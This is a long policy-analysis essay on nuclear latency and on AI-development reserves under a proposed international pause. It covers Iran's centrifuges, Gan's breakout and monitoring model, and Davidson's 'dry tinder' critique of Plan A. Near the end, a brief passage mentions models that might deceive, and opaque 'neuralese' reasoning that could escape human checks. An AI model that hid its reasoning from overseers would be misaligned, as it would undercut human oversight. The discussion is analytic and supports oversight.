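Japan's ability to build nuclear weapons did not stop North Korea from carrying out its first nuclear test in October 2006, but it may have given Japan leverage over its protector, the United States. After the test, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to confirm that the American alliance was solid. Foreign minister Taro Aso then said that Japan was absolutely not considering nuclear weapons of its own. Ford thinks that Japan's unused ability made Washington more eager to reassure it.

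For a statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) listed the known plants from 1939 to 2012 for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. They counted a country with such a plant as latent. They compared countries year by year and found that latent ones were less likely to be the target of militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

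Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark (2017) were more doubtful about the benefits of latency. They argued that it does not bring the advantages of an actual arsenal and can bring pressure from other states, such as sanctions. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann tries to explain why the evidence is mixed. He describes three ways in which latency can deter. A state can threaten to build weapons if another state harms its interests, threaten a nuclear attack at some later date, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has a bomb. He finds that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase influence, but can also lead to arms races and preventive attacks.

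These studies support a modest conclusion. Countries that build enrichment plants tend to be richer and better protected than others, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effect of the plant from those of wealth and alliances. A plant is also a rough measure of readiness, because one country with a plant may be weeks from a bomb and another years. And the studies mostly measure conflict, but a state that avoids a fight with a latent power might still abandon an agreement with it.

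### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran comes closest to a real test, because it kept a reserve under an agreement and used it after another party left. Before the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The deal cut this to 6,104 and allowed 5,060 of them to enrich. Iran was allowed to store most of the others at its Natanz site rather than destroy them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the stored centrifuges, and Iran could draw on them for replacements. Iran also cut its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, shipping most of the excess to Russia, and promised to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, compared with about 90 percent for weapons-grade uranium.

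American officials judged the deal by Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Building the bomb would have taken longer.

| Date | Iran's program | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the deal | About 19,000 centrifuges installed | 2 to 3 months |
| From January 2016, under the deal | 6,104 installed, the rest removed | At least 12 months |
| January 2021 | Limits abandoned, enrichment to 20 percent | 3 to 4 months |
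| February 2023 | Advanced centrifuges, enrichment to 60 percent | About 12 days |

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and on enrichment. By November it was enriching again at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and in January 2020 it said it would accept no further limits on its operations. It began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April, days after an act of sabotage at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel. It installed more advanced centrifuges, including a type that the deal had put in storage. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, gave Congress the estimate of 12 days in 2023 and said the figure had been about 12 months when the United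 States left.

Iran's reserve centrifuges didn't deter the United States from leaving the nuclear deal, although inspectors had counted them and nobody doubted that Iran could restart them. Readiness to rebuild could deter a rival that leaves to gain a lead, but the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons. It left to use sanctions to force Iran to accept stricter terms, and restarting the centrifuges could not prevent that pressure.

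The reserve did give Iran leverage, since Iran could raise enrichment one step at a time and offer to reverse each step. Iran got talks on restoring the deal, which opened in Vienna in April 2021 with the United States taking part indirectly. The talks ended without an agreement, and Iran did not get the sanctions relief it wanted.

The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Although American intelligence agencies had assessed that March that Iran was not building a weapon, Israel attacked on 13 June, and American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. By March 2026, according to Inkstick's *In a nuclear world arms control is the only true deterrent*, further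 American and Israeli strikes had killed Iran's Supreme Leader and degraded its nuclear and military infrastructure, and Trump was demanding "unconditional surrender".

Iran's nuclear readiness was not the only cause of the war. Israel also feared Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported, and had already weakened those groups and Iran's air defenses in 2024. Still, the enrichment program was the main stated reason for the June 2025 attack. Iran had come close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies without having one to deter them, which is the danger Schelling described. Attacking an American or Chinese AI reserve would be riskier, because either country could respond with nuclear weapons.

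### Why coming second matters more in AI

Schell's argument depends on the fact that a country that rebuilds late can still threaten terrible damage with a few nuclear warheads. Glaser, although a critic, agreed that if a state's means of rearming survive, a rival with a head start cannot stop it from regaining the ability to inflict nuclear damage. That reduces what the rival can gain from its lead but does not eliminate it. Glaser also thought that a small arsenal would probably be enough to deter if an enemy could not destroy it first.

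A party that restarts AI development late gets no such guarantee. Its second-best model may help its economy and its army, but it doesn't automatically threaten the leader. The leader may also keep pulling ahead. Suppose two parties follow the same path, one always two months behind the other. If capability doubles once a year, the leader's systems are about 12 percent more capable. If AI systems speed up research until capability doubles every week, the same two months make the leader's systems about 400 times as capable. These rates are invented, and nobody knows whether research could accelerate so much. But the possibility is one of the main reasons groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want limits, so it would be odd to ignore it when judging a hedge.

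Some of the contrast comes from idealising the nuclear case. Schelling and Kahn both expected that the first state to rebuild would use its lead before the others caught up. If they were right, coming second would be disastrous with nuclear weapons too.

AI leads have also proved hard to keep. The gap between American and Chinese models is about seven months, and some methods would keep spreading between countries even under strict security. A follower with plenty of chips may therefore close a gap that looks permanent, unless the leader's progress speeds up faster than its methods leak.

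The strongest reason to doubt that the difference is decisive is that AI limits would leave nuclear arsenals in place. If the United States or China left and gained a lead of months, the other could still destroy its cities. The leader would have to find a way around those weapons before it could dictate terms. Strategists worry that advanced AI could help it do so by locating submarines or improving missile defense, but these methods would have to work almost perfectly. Until they did, the laggard would have a guarantee of survival that the states in Schell's world lacked.

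That guarantee covers little beyond survival. A nuclear threat is not a credible answer to a rival that uses better AI to win markets, break into computer networks or design better conventional weapons. A second difference, which gets less attention, is why states want the technology. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?* argues that much of the case for deterring with the ability to rebuild assumes that states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. Some countries seem to have had other motives, which a rival's readiness to rebuild would not remove. Almost every government would want more advanced AI for reasons besides deterrence. A country that expected new medicines and faster growth might leave the limits even if it knew that its rival would follow the next day.

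Some governments may also find it hard to make a threat to restart believable. If a government signed because it believed, as Scher and colleagues do, that building superintelligence could be catastrophic for everyone, restarting would mean joining the race it feared. A rival might doubt that it would do this, much as Waltz doubted that a country without finished weapons could protect its allies. The government might still prefer a dangerous race to a rival's victory, and most governments would probably say so in public. Its preparations would not settle the rival's doubt, because they would show only that it was able to race.

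Because of this difference between the two technologies, an AI hedge has to meet a higher standard than a nuclear one, but it can still be useful. A nuclear reserve can deter if a small part of it survives and works, whereas an AI reserve has to be fast and large enough to compete with the rival's own restart, and the party has to start it before the rival takes the lead. A reserve of 100,000 sealed chips that had aged for three years while the rival bought new ones would deter very little, although warheads of the same age would have lost almost none of their value.

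## The time left to respond: a model of both effects

A party that answers a rival's exit has to restart before the rival takes the lead, so the value of its hedge depends on how much time it has. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of that time in November 2026. In his main example, a leader and a follower agree to pause frontier AI for three years, and either could secretly continue. If the other finds out soon enough, it restarts and the two race. In the model, a hedge affects the time to respond in two ways. A quicker restart gives a party more time, and compute that builds up during the pause gives it less.

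Gan measures capability on an index that runs from 0, where an AI system can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that without limits the leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1. He took this figure and several others from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project. The group offered the 18 months as an example and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance at that stage.

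### How long a follower needs to catch up

The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, for example by reading its papers, training on its models' outputs or stealing its code. Gan calls this copying *diffusion*. It is fast while there is a lot to copy and stops when the follower catches up. If the leader halts, the follower therefore closes most of the gap quickly and the rest mainly through its own research.

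The simplest version of the model uses four quantities:

- G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts.
- a is the capability that the follower gains each month through its own research.
- δ (delta) is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.
- u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, or δG₀/a.

Each month the gap G shrinks by a + δG. Solving that equation gives the gap t months after the halt:

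G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G(t) is zero. Setting it to zero and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, T*:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

T* is always longer than the *raw lead*, the number of months by which the follower trails while both sides are moving. The raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀). The more the follower depends on diffusion, the more T* exceeds the raw lead.

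The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses 6 months for the lead and 12 for the catch-up time. For T* to be twice the raw lead, u must be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, gives 81 percent, with diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month. He infers these values from the two lead times rather than measuring them directly. Diffusion's share would be 94 percent with a raw lead of 4 months and 58 percent with one of 8.

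Other evidence points to a large role for copying. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would trail by 13 to 14 months, about twice the present gap, if it could not build on American progress. That figure relies partly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that training on the outputs of American models lets China close about half of the lead that American compute would otherwise produce. The gap may soon widen. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data such copying yields by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

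### When a breakout pays

A breakout succeeds if the follower reaches the leader's paused frontier before the leader has noticed and restarted. Gan subtracts the leader's restart delay, ℓ (the reconstitution time of earlier sections), from the catch-up time and calls the remainder the *response window*, w. The term is narrower here than in earlier sections because it covers only the time inspectors have to find the breakout.

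He then gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Survival is worth 1, and control over the results of advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets away with a breakout. A catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

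| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each gains by advancing whatever the other does, so without inspections they race.

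Suppose that inspectors would detect a secret program at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that they catch it within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the rival restarts and the cheater gets 1.0, and if they don't, it gets 3.2. Cheating stops paying when its expected payoff falls to the 2.5 that compliance brings, which leads to the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

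The symbol ξ (xi) stands for the temptation to break out. It compares a country's gain from an unanswered breakout with its gain from cooperation, both measured relative to a race. A shorter window requires more findings per month.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that minimum, inspectors would catch only 32 percent of secret programs in time. That would make cheating unprofitable on these payoffs, but it would not reassure a government that cared mostly about the 68 percent they missed. Holding a cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring.

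Each country also has to pay for inspections, which Gan prices at 27 per unit of m. No country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The minimum m needed for deterrence equals this maximum when the window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the *critical window*. If the window is any shorter, adequate inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to its members.

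### What a quick restart buys

Each month the leader needs to restart leaves inspectors with one less month. For restart delays of up to two months, Gan computed the last date in the pause at which the agreement could still hold.

| Restart delay | Catch-up time the leader needs | Last date, baseline monitoring cost | Last date, half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 | Month 31.8 |
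| 1 month | 7.89 months | Month 14.8 | Month 30.6 |
| 2 months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 | Month 25.4 |

At the baseline cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Since the catch-up time starts at 12 months, a leader that needed more than about five months to restart could not support the agreement even on its first day. Developers restarted within weeks after the short pauses of August 2026, but a team that had trained nothing large for two years might well need more than five months.

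*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reached a similar conclusion without the numbers. Under an agreement that depends on verification alone, each side could respond to a sudden exit just as quickly, so neither could build a large lead by leaving. The paper makes an exception for cases where states believe a few hours' head start would be decisive.

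### What growing compute costs

In Gan's pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. He assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks out at month 24 therefore has 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity it began with, while the gap it has to close has not changed.

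| Month of the pause | Follower's window, no restart delay | Monitoring needed, findings per month | Payoff from cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but the inspections would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race, so neither would agree to them. The payoff with inspections falls below the payoff from a race at month 18.9. A fixed detection standard would also fail. Finding a breakout after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that broke out in month 12 would overtake the leader before it was found.

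If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Of the inputs Gan varied one at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring moved the date most. Lengthening the unrestrained period from 18 months to 36 moved it only to month 19.1.

A six-month doubling time is fairly fast for chips alone. The growth rates that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 imply that raw compute doubles about every nine months and the capacity to run AI agents every five to six months. Which rate applies depends on how much of the research would be done by agents.

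Gan also assumes that no treaty can affect the growth of compute. If compute stopped growing, the catch-up time in his model would stay constant. Some researchers want to stop that growth by halting production of chips that can train frontier models and retiring the existing ones, which they say could sustain a pause for a decade or more. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* outlines the idea.

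### Weighing one against the other

Gan varies the restart delay and the growth of compute separately, and no country in his model decides how large a hedge to keep. His equations still allow a rough conversion between the two effects. The date of a breakout affects the follower's catch-up only through the compute the follower has by then, which doubles every six months. A follower that doubled its compute overnight would therefore reach each later level of compute six months earlier, and the agreement would last until month 12.9 instead of 18.9.

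By the same calculation, a one-month restart delay does as much damage as a 60 percent increase in the follower's compute, and a two-month delay does as much as multiplying that compute by 2.5. The leader could cut its restart from two months to almost nothing by keeping its data centers busy with customers, and the follower might respond by building more of its own. The agreement would still last longer than before if the follower ended up with less than 2.5 times the compute it would otherwise have had. That is a large margin, although the figure depends on all of Gan's inputs.

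It also leaves out the follower's fear that the leader will use its own reserve to break out. In the main example, Gan assumes that a secret leader program would always take 12 months. When he let that time shrink as compute grew, and assumed that a breakout became decisive after covering the first 12 months of unrestrained progress, the last date moved from month 18.9 to month 12.4. In that case, the leader's own stock of compute ends the agreement, because inspectors have too little time to catch the leader.

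In this model, a cheater runs at full speed from the first day of its breakout. If it first had to reassemble staff and rewire data centers, and inspectors could notice these preparations, the window would grow by about the length of that delay. Two countries with equally slow restarts would have roughly the same window as two countries with instant restarts. Readiness lengthens the window only if the responder has it and the cheater doesn't, and no kind of reserve described so far ensures that by itself.

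### Rivals that are nearly equal

At the same level of capability, the calibrated follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's speed, about what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. Gan also tested stronger followers, which depend less on diffusion but are still six months behind the leader and keeping pace with it when the pause begins.

| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Share of its progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start | Last date |
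|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 0.71 | None | 6.0 months | Never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months | Never |

Diffusion slows as the gap closes but a follower's own research doesn't, so a follower that relies on its own research closes the last part of the gap much faster. Deterring the follower in the bottom row takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the one in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months, and an agreement could then begin even with that follower.

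China may be stronger than Gan assumes in the main example. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, and Chinese labs use their compute equally well, their own research would run at about a quarter of the American speed. That is close to the table's second row, where the agreement lasts about eight months, much less than the five years intended for the pause in *Plan A*.

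If the two countries are equal in capability too, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead on the first day and the window as defined above is zero. Gan then asks how large a lead would be decisive. If it is the progress that an unrestrained program makes in its first Δ (delta) months, a breakout in month d of the pause takes this long:

w(d) = ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)] / γ

Here γ (gamma) is the growth rate of research capacity, 0.058 a month when capacity doubles every year. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can never begin. If it takes a nine-month lead, the agreement lasts until month 5.7. It lasts until month 12.4 if the decisive lead is 12 months, and until month 22.8 if it is 18. Two equal powers could therefore sustain a pause for a time, but only if a short lead would not be decisive for either.

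The last date also depends on expectations about the race. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of control in a race instead of half, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 60 percent it moves to month 2.9. The follower then has less to gain from cooperation and more to gain from cheating.

An earlier model, in the draft paper *IAEA Solution* (2022), also found that whether restraint is possible depends on the gap between the rivals. In the model, the leader shares some of its technology, and in return the laggard holds back from the most dangerous work. Under some conditions, such a bargain exists only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

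### Whether the responder would restart

All of these dates assume that a country which discovers a breakout really does restart. Gan works out when that is in its interest. Restarting has to be worth more than waiting, which requires:

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

The left side is what the responder recovers, which is its share of control, χ (chi), times the value of control, Z, times the chance of no catastrophe when both race. The right side is the extra cost of development, c − d, plus the extra risk to survival, whose value is Y, when two countries advance instead of one. In the main example the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat is credible.

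The condition holds by a narrow margin. With the other inputs unchanged, it fails if the responder puts the chance of catastrophe in a race above 53 percent, or expects less than a third of control from racing late. Many advocates of AI limits would accept at least one of those views.

Gan's model of AI development implies a far worse race than the payoffs above. In the model, a race from the first day of the pause ends in catastrophe with a probability of 80 percent, against 2.3 percent if both countries keep to a 36-month pause. With those risks in the payoffs, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather wait than restart, so its hedge would not deter a rival, however much monitoring it did. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months restarting becomes the better choice. But the time left to respond is also shrinking,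 and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement can hold only until month 10.4, about four months later.

If the chance of catastrophe without any restraint were 25 percent instead of 75, the threat to restart would be credible from the beginning, but the pause would be worth too little to justify the cost of its inspections. The agreement would fail after month 0.1, or after month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

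*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about the responder's position. It models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, in which the winner dominates the loser completely and the loser cannot retaliate. A player that waits does not reduce the chance of a global disaster, so the harm from a disaster, which would restrain a nuclear attacker, does not affect the decision and both sides go ahead.

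In Gan's terms, that paper sets the late responder's share of control near zero, and Gan's own condition also fails at that value. The two models differ mainly in how much they assume a party can recover by starting second. Gan also lets the danger rise with the number of countries racing, which gives each country a reason to hold back that is absent from the other model.

### Other models, and what Gan's leaves out

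There is no known published reply to Gan, but other models of the same rivalry show which of his assumptions matter. In RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon (2026), until AGI arrives, rivals repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat. Verification becomes less effective as they come to believe that AGI is near, because little time remains to punish a cheater. The time left to respond in this model depends on beliefs about the future and would shrink even if nobody bought another chip.

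Sytsma and Moon also account for the military and commercial secrets that inspections can expose, whereas Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this risk of exposure is why arms control is so rare. If governments took it into account, they would accept less monitoring, and every date above would come sooner. In the RAND model, whether restraint is feasible depends on the rival that transparency would harm more.

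The cost of monitoring would probably not stay fixed either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that better algorithms lower the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, while better hardware fits the same compute into smaller buildings, so inspectors have to search for ever smaller sites. By month 12, a rise of about 25 percent in the cost of monitoring would end Gan's agreement.

Sabotage is missing from his game too. A country that could sabotage a rival's program would have another way to respond to a breakout besides restarting its own. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a single-round game in which they sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth.

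Gan invented the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values of survival and control. He describes his dates as boundaries that follow from the stated inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. Doubling the monitoring cost, for instance, rules out the agreement from the start. His finding that the window shrinks has a firmer basis. It requires only that compute keeps growing and that a follower can use it, and it held in every variation he tried in which a window existed.

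The most questionable step is his definition of losing. He counts a country as having lost its strategic position once the rival passes its paused frontier, even if the country would later regain the lead. In the calibrated model, the leader does regain it. A follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to copy and must continue at its own slow pace. Even if the leader never notices and restarts only when the pause ends in month 36, it has 64 times its original compute by then, so it completes the remaining 18 months of progress in 3.6 months and finishes first.

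If only finishing first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat and a slow restart does no harm. Gan's dates apply only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it for cyberattacks or weapons design before the leader recovered. The value of such a lead is far from certain, since the leader would still have its nuclear weapons.

An agreement can also gain time without a hedge. Gan calculates that cooperation would become safer and would hold until month 25.5 if both countries committed to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. Negotiators could also schedule an earlier restart or tighten the detection standard as the pause went on.

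The model makes two simplifications that favour the agreement. It leaves out the trust the countries would need to choose the better outcome, since mutual racing remains possible even when all his conditions hold. It also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If false alarms were possible, a party that needs months to restart would have to act on its first suspicion, whereas a party that can restart in days could spend most of the window checking whether the report was true.

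## What reserves do if the agreement collapses

Gan's model shows how growing compute shortens the time an agreement can hold. Growing compute also changes the race that would follow a collapse, since each side would enter it with everything it had built in the meantime. Tom Davidson raised this objection to *Plan A* in July 2026, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by the research organisation Forethought.

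### A faster race with more entrants

Thomas Larsen, who helped write *Plan A*, told a critic that the plan recommends scaling quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts and pausing only then. Zvi Mowshowitz includes the exchange in his survey of responses to the plan, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. If the deal collapsed after that point, each side would already have models that could do much of the research on their successors. The number of chips available to run those models and their experiments would largely determine how fast each side advanced.

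In the scenario, compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, roughly a hundredfold in total, and then about another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would run about 25 times faster. Gan's rule, under which quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, gives a smaller speedup. The table applies both estimates to an intelligence explosion that would take a year with 2030 compute.

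| Collapse at the start of | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration, five times faster per tenfold | Duration, Gan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | About 15 days | About 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 14 hours | Under 4 days |

The shortest of these times are hard to believe, because some research takes time however many chips are available. Suppose a tenth of the original year, about five weeks, was spent waiting for things that more compute could not speed up. A collapse in 2033 would then lead to an explosion lasting about seven weeks, and a collapse in 2040 to one lasting just over five. Either would still leave governments very little time to understand what was happening and react.

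A party that left could speed up further by using every published algorithm that the consortium overseeing *Plan A* had banned. In an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Davidson defined effective compute as software times physical compute. If the banned methods made each operation ten times as productive, a party with 100 times the chips would have 1,000 times the effective compute. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement drew a related conclusion about accidents, that a simple algorithmic breakthrough would matter far more in a world that had built up chips and held back algorithms than in one that had done the opposite.

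Davidson also worries that during the 2030s more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and know-how to start a dangerously fast explosion, and that any one of them could end the pause. If each capable project had, hypothetically, a 2 percent chance of breaking out in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breakout in ten years would be 33 percent with two projects and 87 percent with ten.

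*Plan A* deliberately lets multiple companies in multiple countries reach comparable levels so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This guards against one company or government holding too much power, but it also increases the number of parties that could break the deal.

### The earlier dispute over compute overhang

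Critics of pauses made a similar argument years before *Plan A*. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics answered that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so the first models afterwards would be far ahead of the last ones before it, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from anything in between. In February 2023, OpenAI had argued that developing advanced AI sooner might be safer, partly because it would leave less of a *compute overhang*, which is unused capacity that allows a sudden jump in what AI can do.

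The overhang from a short pause is small. The world's compute has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, and six months of growth at that rate adds roughly 60 percent. Companies also buy chips partly because they expect to train bigger models on them, so a cap that looked lasting would reduce their orders. A jump in progress after the pause uses up the overhang, and if progress then returns to its old pace, the pause has still gained some time.

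The dry tinder argument is an objection to the last of these replies. When AI systems do the research, extra compute speeds up every later step as well as the first jump, so progress does not return to its old pace. But the argument depends on how fast chips accumulate. Davidson's hundredfold increase in three years comes from the scenario's building boom. If compute grew 2.6 times a year, it would increase about 18-fold in three years, and an explosion would run about 7 times faster instead of 25 times.

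How much the agreement adds to the danger also depends on when the race would have happened without it. Davidson compares a collapse in 2033 or 2040 with an intelligence explosion starting around 2030, when the scenario expects one. If AI could not automate its own research until 2035 even without limits, companies would have built most of the same data centers by then, and the agreement would have added little.

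Critics of pauses also doubt that the time gained is worth much. Mowshowitz quotes the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, who asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Mythos is a 2026 Anthropic model whose abilities alarmed the White House. One of *Plan A*'s authors partly agrees, and thinks a pause that comes too early or is badly run can leave the world worse off, with its political will and its lead used up and more chips in place. This is one reason the plan waits until models are near the level that worries its authors, but that timing also makes the dry tinder so dangerous.

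### How likely the authors think a collapse is

The same author reported that a colleague who studied how such a deal might decline put the chance of it breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years at about 50 percent. Another colleague estimated that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. Given that estimate and the possibility that neither government would try, the author put the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at about 20 percent. That figure includes cases where the project comes close enough to force the other parties to act.

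A team member, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's survey, gave a lower estimate of about 10 percent for a covert project reaching the level of top human experts, undetected, before 2040. The two figures describe different events, since a project can force others to act even if it is detected. The team member reasoned that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal, and that monitors would make it hard to use the legal expert-level models for secret research.

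These estimates are judgments. The one for covert projects comes from a model, but its authors chose the inputs, and there are no past AI agreements to show how such deals end. If the 50 and 20 percent risks were independent, the deal would have about a 40 percent chance of avoiding both for ten years.

If the 50 percent chance of collapse came from a risk that was the same every year, that risk would be about 7 percent a year, and the chance of a collapse within the first three years would be about 19 percent. The other 31 points would fall after 2033, when compute had already grown a hundredfold. On the team's numbers, then, a collapse would more likely than not happen with a large stock of compute already in place.

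### Why the answer depends on the starting risk

Whether this makes the agreement a mistake depends on how dangerous AI would have been without it. Davidson contrasts two people. One thinks an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, so making it 100 times faster can hardly make things worse. The other puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and expects no software-driven explosion by default, because a shortage of compute would hold the research back. For the second person, the build-up makes the world more dangerous by removing that shortage.

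Scher and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to extinction. They also report that many experts put the chance that AI causes extinction at around 10 percent.

A short calculation shows where the two part ways. Let q be the chance that the deal collapses, s the risk of catastrophe if it holds, and r the risk in the race after a collapse. The risk with a deal is then:

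(1 − q) × s + q × r

Suppose q is 50 percent and a deal that holds cuts the risk to 1 percent. The pessimist puts the risk without a deal at 99 percent. Even if a collapse led to a race that made catastrophe certain, the total risk with the deal would be 50.5 percent, so the deal lowers the risk however large the reserves it leaves. For someone who starts at 10 percent, the deal breaks even when r, the risk after a collapse, is 19 percent. If a collapse raised the risk to 40 percent, the total risk with the deal would be 20.5 percent, about twice the risk without it.

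Built-up capacity may also make collapse more likely, as Davidson argues. Raising q to 80 percent lowers the optimist's break-even to about 12 percent, while the pessimist still prefers the deal. However, years of safety research before a collapse would lower r, which is the main benefit the AI Futures Project expects from delay. Davidson's objection succeeds only if the harm from the extra speed outweighs the benefit of the extra knowledge.

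*Plan A* is closer to the pessimist. One of its authors puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent with no slowdown, 50 percent with ten years of crude compute caps, and 95 percent if the plan goes as the scenario describes. A future that isn't great need not be a catastrophe, so these numbers don't translate exactly into the risk of one. But someone who starts near 80 percent risk can accept everything Davidson says about dry tinder and still want the deal. Much of the disagreement about reserves is therefore about how dangerous the default path is, which analysis of chips will not settle.

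### Why let compute grow at all

The AI Futures Project knew about the problem when it published, and Davidson had raised it on a draft. It kept the build-up for several reasons, the first being that safer methods need more computing power. Today's reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, which people can check for signs of deception. A more efficient model might reason in numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call *neuralese*. The parties could ban neuralese and use more chips to recover the lost capability.

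Chips are also easier to guard than ideas, because inspectors can watch a data center. If permitted progress came from better algorithms, those algorithms would leak to secret projects, and stopping the leaks would require the secrecy that *Plan A* is meant to abolish. The plan also relies on large numbers of AI systems to do safety research that might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and those systems need chips.

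There is also a political reason. According to Mowshowitz, the group rejected a complete shutdown because it expected such an agreement to be unstable. In its view, the parties need to keep moving forward and share some of the gains. The group holds this view tentatively, and a member of the AI Futures Project conceded in the discussion under the announcement that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

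Davidson agrees that gaining capability through compute is probably safer than gaining it through software, and calls this "a big deal". He would still start by banning new chip factories and data centers and letting software advance slowly, because that choice is easier to reverse. If people then found that they couldn't trust neuralese models, they could build more chips, whereas undoing a chip buildup would mean destroying immensely valuable equipment.

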